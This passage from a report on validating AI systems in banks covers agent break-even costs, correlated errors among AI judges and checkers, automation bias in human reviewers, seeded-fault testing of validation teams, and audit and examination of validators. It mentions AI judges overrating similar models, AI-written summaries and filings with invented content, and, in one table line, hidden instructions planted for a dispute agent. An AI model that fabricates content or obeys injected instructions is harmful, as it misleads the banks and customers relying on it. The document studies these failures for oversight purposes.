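| 50 | ($2,000 + $100) / $150 | 14.0 |

Under the earlier staffing assumptions, 67 hours is about a sixth of the work on a high-tier model, so an agent might be able to save that much. A low-tier model takes only 40 hours, so no agent could save 67 hours on it.

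The hours saved are net of any work the agent creates for people. If the agent saves a validator 30 hours of analysis and drafting, but the validator spends 12 hours checking its work and the developers spend 6 answering its questions, the net saving is 12 hours, which is not enough even over 50 reviews.

The average saving also has to be reliable. Ahmadi Achachlouei would pass an agent only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the break-even figure, here 14 hours. Suppose a bank measures 20 reviews with and without the agent and finds an average saving of 18 hours, with a standard deviation of 15. The interval runs from about 11 to 25 hours, so the agent fails for now and the bank needs more data.

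Banks can underestimate the fixed cost because the agent is itself an AI system that needs validation. At the hours assumed earlier, a yearly validation and two change reviews take 320 hours, or $48,000. If the vendor updates the underlying model every month and the bank gives each update a 60-hour review, the change reviews alone cost $108,000 a year. The bank also has to write its own rules for the agent, since the April guidance excludes it.

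The formula leaves out the value of the faults an agent finds. The 36 unexpected defaults among self-employed borrowers cost the bank $259,200, at $7,200 each. An agent that saved no time could still be worth buying if it found such faults early and no cheaper method would. A fixed calibration check would be a cheaper way to find this one.

### Why two AI systems make the same mistake

A bank might have a second AI system check an agent's work instead of checking it itself. This helps only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes.

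*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for company and, where known, design. When one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

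Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted Cohen's kappa to measure similarity between models in a way that accuracy alone does not inflate. Their measure compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy. Observed agreement is based on the probability each model gives to each answer, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

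Nine AI judges then graded 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real ability, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge estimated that a small model from its own family was right 71% of the time and that a larger model from another developer was right 67% of the time. But the larger model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, including when the models came from different developers.

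Newer work shows how little a larger panel may add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others.

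Panels of AI judges can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, calculated that its 21 judge setups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. The gain came mainly from mixing model families, and new prompts for the same family added little. Using a different type of judge does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different class of AI judge.

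Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of the false statements in developers' reports and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many.

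The formula also shows what a bank gains by choosing a checker from another developer. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' verdicts another way, joint acceptance rose slightly. A bank may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate checker than by choosing a less similar one.

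This makes the trend toward similar mistakes less alarming. If better models cut the two acceptance rates to 2% and 1% while the correlation rises to 0.5, only about 0.7% of false statements get past both checkers, down from 2.5%. But the second checker now catches 64% of the false statements the first accepts, down from 75%, so its agreement adds less evidence that a statement is true.

Without knowing the right answers, a bank can detect some errors that two checkers share. For example, it can ask each checker two separate questions, whether a segment's default rate is above 5% and whether it is 5% or lower. Only one can be true, so if both checkers answer yes to both questions, they have made the same error. The method cannot detect a shared error when both checkers answer yes to the false one and no to the true one.

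Of these experiments, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest to a validator's work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 64 of the 150 errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed 65. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The 85 was the mixed pair's best result among the available runs. An automatic matching program decided which errors counted as found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

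### Where the skills gap goes

An AI finding is often much easier to check than to make. If an agent reports that a segment had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20, an analyst who would never have looked at that segment can confirm the figures in a few minutes. A small bank with two generalists could use this to find faults it would otherwise miss, even if the agent overlooks many others. Ahmadi Achachlouei's project gives this view some support, since AI-assisted reviews led by the author found all nine defects in suites that had passed every check.

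False alarms reduce the benefit. In Song's experiment, only about 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, so a person would have to read about 36 findings to confirm ten. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but a person would have to check them to find out.

A report of no faults is much harder to check. Suppose an agent reviews 200 models, 20 of which have a serious fault, and catches 16 without any false alarms. It passes the other 184, including four faulty ones. If a validator then fully reviews 20 of those 184 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the four is about 37%. The bank will probably find nothing wrong and conclude that the agent is reliable, even though it missed a fifth of the serious faults.

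To measure that miss rate, the bank needs test cases with known faults and harmless decoys, and people who can write the cases and grade the answers. This takes much the same skills the bank lacked to begin with, but fewer people, because one specialist can write cases that test an agent for use on hundreds of models. The specialist has to keep writing new cases, because faults in next year's models may not resemble this year's.

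The people who check the agent's work may also get worse at checking it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. A validator who spends three years approving an agent's findings also gets little practice in making them. The bank could have validators complete some reviews before they see the agent's answer. This would preserve their skill and allow a fair comparison with the agent, but it would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

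On this evidence, AI can narrow the skills gap when it adds findings for a competent person to confirm. If a bank lets an AI system's clean report replace expert review, the skills gap moves to checking the AI system, where it is harder to see. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly recommends that banks combine AI judges with ordinary metrics and expert review, and keep the judges under control. A bank with only one specialist should probably have that person write fixed tests and known-fault cases before buying an agent. The tests will be useful even if the agent adds nothing, and the bank needs the known-fault cases to find out whether the agent helps.

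## Building a validation team and testing whether it finds faults

Automated validation depends on fixed tests and known-fault cases that people have to write. A bank that validates everything from credit scores to agents needs people with different skills. The table lists the main tasks and, for each one, a fault from the earlier examples that a team could miss if none of its members could do that task.

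| Task | What it takes | Fault the team could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy for each group of borrowers | Statistics | The self-employed default almost twice as often as predicted |
| Rebuilding a model and tracing its data | Machine-learning engineering | An input counts phone calls that the bank made after the default |
| Trying limits, broken connections and odd inputs | Software testing | The dispute agent pays the same refund twice |
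| Attacking the system | Security | A hotel's evidence contains hidden instructions for the agent |
| Judging whether a model suits its use | Knowledge of the business | A 24-month default score supports five-year loans |
| Reading contracts and rejection notices | Law | A notice names a factor that counted in the applicant's favor |
| Getting a faulty model changed or stopped | Standing to say no | The bank launches on schedule with a fault that everyone knows about |

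Validators cannot learn the last item from a course, because it depends on who hears their objections and what happens to their bonuses afterward.

People who combine even two of the other skills are hard to find. Arpit Jain, a validator at the British bank NatWest, gives a personal account in CeFPro Connect's *How Model Risk Management Is Evolving in the Age of AI* (2026). Jain finds strong mathematicians comparatively easy to recruit, but says very few understand why model risk management exists. People who know lending or financial crime well can explain a model's limits to a committee, but often lack the technical depth to prove their point.

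A team can manage without all-rounders if its members understand enough of each other's work. A statistician might find that the self-employed default more often than the model predicts, without knowing why. A former loan officer on the same team may know that many of them state their income before business expenses.

### Hiring and training

Online tests and self-assessment are poor ways to choose validators. For the study in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) first advertised on public forums for expert and novice data scientists. They received 400 responses with high scores on an established test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Almost all had also rated themselves highly on a second questionnaire. The researchers discarded that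 round and recruited again through universities, industry groups and personal contacts.

A bank could give each candidate an hour to examine a small model with two planted faults, while an experienced validator watches and asks questions.

Most banks train the people they have. In American Banker's *Banks and credit unions say they're growing more fluent in AI* (2026), a survey of 206 people in banking and payments, 63% said their departments build AI skills through informal sharing and learning on the job. Only 35% mentioned formal internal training and 25% hiring, while 27% had no measure of AI literacy. The survey covers AI skills in general, and the skill respondents wanted most was understanding AI tools and how to use them. An employee can be good at using a chatbot without knowing how to estimate its error rate.

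Jain prefers to train validators in sessions where colleagues work through real models and real data problems, rather than in lectures by one expert. Jain also recommends rotating people between building and validating models, with rotations long enough for them to live with the consequences of their decisions. The advice is plausible, but Jain gives no figures on whether people trained this way find more faults. Rotation also creates a conflict of interest, because a developer who moves to validation should not review a model they built last year.

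NatWest brings validators into projects early, while developers are still choosing data and a design. The validators only advise at that stage and form their official opinion later, from documented evidence. Early advice is easy to act on, but a validator who suggested a design may be reluctant to criticize it. A bank with enough staff can have one validator advise and another write the opinion.

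### Specialist, mixed, outside and shared teams

A bank can organize these people in several ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | Knowledge kept in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI team | High, and partly wasted if the bank has few AI systems | Good, if the team reports separately from developers | Deep, but a few resignations can remove it |
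| Mixed teams of AI specialists and other validators | Slower reviews at first, while people learn from each other | Good, on the same condition | Spread across many people |
| Outside validators | High hourly price, but nothing when idle | No stake in the launch, but an interest in repeat business | Little, unless employees work alongside them |
| Experts shared among small banks | Low for each bank | Good at each bank, though all depend on the same judgment | Some, if each bank employs a person who can question the expert |

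The cheapest choice depends mainly on how much work a bank has. Suppose a specialist costs $210,000 a year for 1,400 working hours, and an outside firm charges $350 an hour. Hiring is cheaper for a bank with more than 600 hours of work a year. A small bank with 400 hours would pay the firm $140,000. Three such banks could instead share one specialist for $70,000 each, with 200 hours to spare.

Small banks have wanted to share validation staff and standards for years. During the pandemic's mass resignations, American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reported that their trade association was asking federal agencies to allow it. The association also noted that guidance at the time required each bank to employ someone able to manage its outside suppliers. That requirement limits the savings from sharing, but a bank where nobody can question the expert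 has no way to notice bad work.

Sharing experts also means that one expert's mistake can affect every member bank. If an expert never thinks to check for inputs recorded after the default, all the banks will approve models with that fault. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, a reply to proposals from an international body of financial regulators, calls this kind of risk "correlated control failure". The banks could reduce it by having a different expert repeat a few reviews each year.

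For a large bank, mixed teams with a small core of specialists are probably the best compromise. The specialists can write tests for everyone and join particular reviews, and other validators can learn from them while reviewing systems whose business purpose they already understand. Outside firms are still useful for rare work, such as test attacks on an AI agent. The contract should require the firm to hand over its test code, and a bank employee should run the tests with the firm at least once.

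### Whether seeing inside a model helps people find its errors

Experiments on how people use models and explanations suggest that even a well-organized team of capable people may not find many faults.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices, most with help from a simple linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its output. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model. A further group made estimates without a model.

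The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, the predicted price was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. The short formula helped people predict the model's output, but it did not make them follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results.

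In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula again made participants worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

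The participants were lay people making quick estimates, so the results apply better to a loan officer with a score on the screen than to a validator with several weeks. The bank could ask loan officers for their own view before showing them the score, and have software flag unusual applications. The study also supports transparency, because the researchers knew from reading the model's formula that a third bathroom would make its prediction wrong, and a validator would use the formula in the same way.

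Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to testing validators. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also had either an additive model, with a readable curve for each input, or SHAP explanations of boosted trees. The dataset and the questions about it contained six problems that data scientists commonly face.

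| Problem | How the participants met it | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs recorded the same education | 3 |
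| Arbitrary groups | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Too little evidence | A question asked for improvements based on only 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. The questions nearly pointed out the two problems that most participants noticed. On the other four, participants made 11 of a possible 44 finds (25%). They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the strange spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

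Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw doctored charts that presented the least important inputs as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but few people in either group voiced suspicion, and about two thirds of all respondents leaned toward deploying it. Respondents who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the doctored charts.

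In a study by Naqvi and colleagues, 11 novices and 12 experts explored a dataset with SHAP and then answered ten questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so it may well be chance, and the questions tested how well people read the output rather than whether they could find faults. How the two groups worked is more informative. Novices studied every chart and risked believing too much, while experts used charts selectively to test their own ideas and could be rigid. Naqvi and colleagues see this as a reason to put both on the same team.

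None of the participants in these studies was working as a bank validator, and none had the documents, colleagues and time that a validation allows. The 25% is therefore not an estimate for a bank's team, but it does give a bank a reason to measure how its own team performs.

### People who review AI's work

More recent studies look at people who check an AI system's recommendations or work. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

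*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to cross a decision threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of those cases but abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

People also seem to get the least help from an AI model when it is wrong, which is when they need help most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. Giving people parts of the problem to solve, without the model's answers, did not produce the same imbalance.

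Better displays do not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read an agent's record of its steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

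The best contrary result comes from law, where Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) built an assistant that checks whether a debt collector's court filing meets legal requirements. For each recommendation, it highlights the supporting passage in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through documents.

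The type of reviewer and task may explain much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which the workers had no stake. The legal assistant also let students check a claim against a highlighted sentence in seconds. A validator can likewise ask any AI tool to link each finding to the record, calculation or line of code behind it.

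Highlighting passages does not help with errors of omission, where there is nothing to highlight. Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can help, but they may resent it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which design features that force people to think reduced over-reliance but received lower ratings than easier designs.

### Approving AI decisions one at a time

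Banks often respond to concerns about an AI system by having an employee approve each output. That employee faces the same difficulties as the people in these studies and usually has less time.

Volume is the most obvious problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026 it had nearly done so, but each reviewer was handling about twice as many code changes, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. The code may have been good, automated reviewers may have caught the faults, or some faults may not yet have come to light.

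Even before AI, court reviewers had too little time to check files properly. Worledge and colleagues calculate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. Trained research assistants needed 14 minutes. In an audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

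Time pressure can also make errors worse without making them more frequent. In the tissue study, it left the rate of harmful changes at about 7%, but the experts' estimates moved further from the truth.

A reliable system can also dull its reviewers' attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained invented content. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 67 correct items for every wrong one. The paper also describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial judge, who relied on them in an order that a higher court later set aside.

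At roundtables in February, firms told the Bank of England (2026) that agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, questioned the human in the loop as a way to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. A month later, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told central bankers in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic".

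Approval makes a named person answerable for a decision, and it can work when decisions are few and slow. It is safest when they are also reversible, because the bank can then correct what the approver misses. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, still lists approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example. But if the approver lacks the time or information to refuse, approval gives the bank someone to blame without improving the decision.

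The costs and savings of human review differ greatly between uses. In the earlier example, the dispute agent's ordinary errors cost the bank $30,000 a year over 100,000 cases. If employees took two minutes to approve each case, at $40 an hour, approval would cost about $133,000. Even if they caught 70% of the errors, they would save only $21,000. Another system might recommend 500 business loans a year and be wrong about ten of them, at a cost of $20,000 each. An hour of expert review per loan, at $100 an hour, would cost $50,000, and catching seven of the ten errors would save $140,000.

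The bank could have people approve only large or doubtful refunds. The number they would review depends on the system's accuracy and on how well it flags the cases it may get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

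The FSB also recommends checking whether the overseers are effective, for example by investigating people who always approve. A 100% approval rate is hard to interpret, though, because a careful reviewer of a faultless system would also approve everything. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, the bank has to know that some of the cases were wrong.

### Planting faults to test the team

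A seeded fault is an error that someone plants to see whether a check or reviewer finds it. The method suits approvers, who can receive a few wrong cases among their ordinary work, as well as validation teams. Published results from bank validators are hard to find, but a bank can run the test itself.

Someone outside the team chooses faults, preferably ones that have caused trouble at this bank or another. Each should be serious enough to change a decision if nobody catches it. That person plants the faults in copies of models due for validation, so that no live system is at risk, and leaves other models unaltered. Validators should know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or in which models. At least one developer has to know about the planted faults, because validators will ask the developers questions.

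The organizer includes unaltered models to measure false alarms. A team that objects to everything would find every planted fault, but people would soon ignore its objections. The unaltered models may also contain real faults that nobody knew about, so an independent expert should check every unexpected finding before the organizer counts it as a false alarm.

The bank also has to decide in advance what counts as finding a fault. A report that "data quality could be improved" should not count when the planted fault was a specific input recorded after the default. Before anyone approves the models, the organizer reveals the planted faults and removes them.

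Suppose the team finds 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%. With so few faults, the true detection rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a share p of n cases, known as the Wilson interval, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the team finds 14 of 20 faults in a test, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. The team may therefore be missing anywhere from about half of such faults to one in seven. If it also raises false alarms on three of ten clean models, its false-alarm rate is 30%, with an interval from about 11% to 60%.

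The interval makes small improvements hard to detect. If the team finds 17 of 20 new faults after a year of training, the rise from 70% to 85% could easily be luck. The bank would need about 120 faults in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The calculation also treats the faults as independent, so 20 faults in 20 models give the bank more information than 20 faults in two models that the same validator reviewed.

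The results by type can suggest whom to hire or train:

| Skill needed to find the fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 6 | 5 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the business | 4 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 0 |
| Law | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** |

The team's failure to find any of the three planted security faults suggests a gap in its skills, but it may be chance. A team that normally catches half of such faults would miss three in a row one time in eight. Before recruiting a security expert, the bank could plant ten more security faults, which would cost much less than a salary.

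The test can also measure whether validators have enough standing for lending managers to act on their findings. To do this, the organizer can wait to reveal the faults until the managers have answered the validators' reports, as long as nothing goes live in the meantime. If the managers dismiss four of the 14 findings, the bank would have stopped only ten of the 20 faults, and more training for validators would not recover those four because the validators had already found them.

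Using validations already scheduled saves staff time. If planting, checking and scoring add 20 hours for each of the 30 models, the test takes 600 hours, less than half of one validator's year. Thirty additional middle-tier validations would take 4,800 hours.

### What planted faults cannot represent

A team can use a seeded test to estimate how many real faults the models contained, which its annual count of reported faults doesn't measure. The estimate holds only if the planted faults were as hard to find as the real ones. On that assumption, if the team reported 30 real faults and its detection rate is 70%, the models contained about 43, and the interval around that rate gives a range of 35 to 62.

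Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A planted fault is usually a single change to a sound model, while a real fault can arise from several reasonable choices that do not fit together. A developer who believes in a design will argue for it in a way that one who knows about the test may not, and a planted fault rarely threatens a launch that a senior manager has promised to the board. Reviewers who know that the bank runs tests may also look harder than they otherwise would. On the other hand, an organizer trying to be clever can plant faults too obscure to matter.

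Some faults are impossible to plant in a model. An AI system missing from the inventory never reaches the validators, and a recession that changes how borrowers behave comes after they have finished.

Reintroducing the bank's own past faults makes the test more realistic, provided that the validators do not remember them. But somebody eventually found all of those faults, so the sample leaves out the kind that nobody at the bank has yet learned to recognize. A team could find all 20 planted faults and still miss all faults of that kind.

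## How auditors and bank examiners check the validators

Internal auditors check the validators' work for the bank's board, and examiners check it for the regulator. Neither has time to validate every model again, so both work mainly from the validators' files.

An auditor can often tell from the file that a validation took place, but not whether it was done well. For the 1,000-tree credit score, an auditor can quickly confirm that the report predates the launch, that its author did not build the model, that it includes every test in the bank's policy, and that the developers answered each finding. A report could pass all these checks and still have missed the unexpected defaults among self-employed borrowers. To judge quality, the auditor has to redo some of the work or think of a test that the validator should have run but didn't.

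The American Banker column on questions the April guidance left unanswered notes that Enron had a risk committee, Arthur Andersen had quality controls and WorldCom had internal audit. The columnist argues that these controls existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone. WorldCom is an odd example, because its internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002 by tracing accounting entries themselves, although Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had approved the accounts.

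The word "validated" can also cover very different amounts of evidence, so an inventory that marks 400 models as "validated" can lead readers to assume that all of them were tested equally well. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, describes a similar error with credit ratings in the early 2000s. Investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was a company's bond or a slice of repackaged mortgage securities.

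### One validation file in internal audit

Suppose the auditors pick the credit score from the inventory. They might request these documents:

| Document | What it proves | What to check for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and reason for the tier | Somebody classified the model | Whether lending managers still use the score only for the listed purpose |
| Test plan | The validator planned the work | Whether the thresholds are older than the results |
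| Validation report and its drafts | The validator reached a conclusion | Whether a serious finding became milder between drafts, and why |
| Test code and data | The tests exist | Whether a rerun gives the reported figures |
| Developers' replies and committee minutes | Somebody read the findings | Whether the developers fixed each fault and the validator tested the repair |
| Monitoring reports since launch | Staff still watch the model | Whether faults that appeared later were already visible in the validation data |

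Auditors can learn a lot by rerunning a few simple calculations. Suppose the validators report that 415 of 10,000 borrowers defaulted, against a prediction of 400, and conclude that the model is well calibrated. An auditor with the raw records and a spreadsheet can confirm both figures in an hour. Sorting the records by type of employment would also reveal the gap between predicted and actual defaults among the self-employed, but only if the auditor thinks to do it.

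Manual checks are slower to repeat. Suppose the validator claims to have read the payment histories of 300 loans labeled as repaid and found every label correct, but six were wrong. An auditor who rereads 30 of the 300 at random has about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six. Rereading 100 raises the chance to 91%. Even one wrong label would be reason to distrust the rest of the file, since the validator reported none.

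Auditors may lack the same skills that the validators lack. A bank can lend them a specialist who did not work on the validation file, or hire one for a few weeks. Auditors can also ask for the results of any seeded-fault tests. Under the April guidance, internal audit is no longer assumed to have a role, so some files may reach examiners before anyone has rechecked them.

### The same file in a supervisory examination

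Examiners have much less time than validators. According to another essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), supervisors form nearly all their judgments about banks through examinations, which occupy teams of up to a dozen people and can take six to twelve weeks. Twelve people working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks would work 5,760 hours. The invented bank's validators need about 53,900 hours a year, so even if the largest team spent the longest examination only on models, it would have about a ninth of that time.

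The examiners send the bank a list of requests, discuss the responses with the bank, and follow up. For the credit score, they might start with the validation report and the internal auditors' review of it. If the auditors reran the calibration by group, the examiners could check one of the auditors' figures and move on to another model. If the review is only a completed checklist, the examiners could ask the bank's staff to run the calculation in front of them.

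US examiners mostly seem to be at an earlier stage with AI. Tolomia reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve are asking banks about AI mainly to gather facts and have not required particular practices. Examiners ask in writing and in person, and press banks about higher-risk work such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They can learn from the answers which systems a bank has and which checks it performs, but judging whether those checks are good would take more work.

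In its November framework, the OCC instructs examiners to tailor their work to the materiality of each use of AI. Newsroom America reports that they may add AI-specific questions to their existing reviews of model risk, governance, technology, compliance and operational risk. At a community bank, they should also consider the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. A bank does not have to state separately how much AI risk it will accept (its risk appetite), so examiners should not criticize it merely for not doing so.

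In an October 2025 bulletin for community banks, quoted by the unofficial guide stateofai.pages.dev, the OCC had already promised not to give negative feedback "solely for the frequency or scope" of validation. An examiner who thinks a community bank tested too little therefore needs another reason to object, such as the bank using a model in a way the tests did not cover.

### What an examiner without machine-learning training can judge

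An examiner can check much of the credit-score file without understanding decision trees. The examiner can compare the approved use with the current one and notice that a score built to predict default within 24 months is now used for five-year loans. The dates show whether the validator chose the thresholds before seeing the results and whether the tested version is the one now running. The examiner can also trace ten refused applications from the application form to the rejection letter.

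Examiners can check some statistical claims with one formula. If validators conclude from 59 tests without a failure that a vendor's model fails less than 1% of the time, an examiner can use the zero-failure calculation to show that the tests only support a limit of 5%. For the dispute agent, the examiner can ask staff to attempt a $200.01 refund in the test copy, and then to stop the agent halfway through a case.

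Interviews help too. The American Banker columnist expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test generative AI and agents, and what their effective challenge is. A bank can answer with an organization chart, but it is harder to rehearse an answer if the examiner asks which launch a validator last delayed, what the fault was, and who argued against the delay.

Other faults look like strengths to a generalist, who might be impressed, for example, by the 99.9% accuracy of the card-approval models in the Discover study. It also takes specialist knowledge to judge whether a rejection notice used a sensible comparison group, or whether a test database hid an agent's errors. A generalist can sometimes find out that nobody checked these things, but not what a check would have found.

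### The state examiners' guide

On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released its AI Supervisory Framework. CSBS members are the financial regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. The framework helps state examiners assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to the CSBS announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

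The guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reported. It also covers generative AI, which the federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). An examiner at a state-chartered bank can therefore use it to ask about the policy assistant as well as the credit score. The guide has to serve state-chartered banks that range from small local banks to global ones (CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*).

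State insurance regulators have been working on the same problem for longer. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, describes the information and documents that the commissioner's office may request when it investigates an insurer's AI. Under the national model for such bulletins, insurers should expect requests for their written AI program, an inventory of models, records of vendor checks and evidence of continuing validation.

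The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is also developing a questionnaire for examiners. Under the draft, the answers should influence how examiners view an insurer's risk and how far they investigate. But one part relies on the insurer's own assessment of which systems are high-risk, although regulators may ask how it made that assessment.

A bank examiner who looks only at systems the bank placed in its top tier would have the same blind spot. If the bank had put the payment agent in the low tier because its rules are simple, the examiner would never see it. Suppose a bank has 50 low-tier AI systems and has classified five of them too leniently. An examiner who picks ten at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five, and can then ask how the bank classified the others.

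State insurance regulators have been piloting their questionnaire. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), one participant said in August that the process was effective because of the states' engagement and collaboration. This is an encouraging sign of cooperation, but it does not show whether examiners found more faults with the questionnaire than without it.

### Supervisors' own staff, skills and tools

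Official evidence on examiners' skills consists mostly of the training and advice they have received. The FFIEC, the council that coordinates US bank examiners, told Congress that it had offered several training opportunities on AI, including at its annual conference for IT examiners, according to *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of regulatory news by the company Tandem. The number of courses offered does not measure how many examiners could rebuild the 1,000-tree model or would notice that a calibration test by group was missing.

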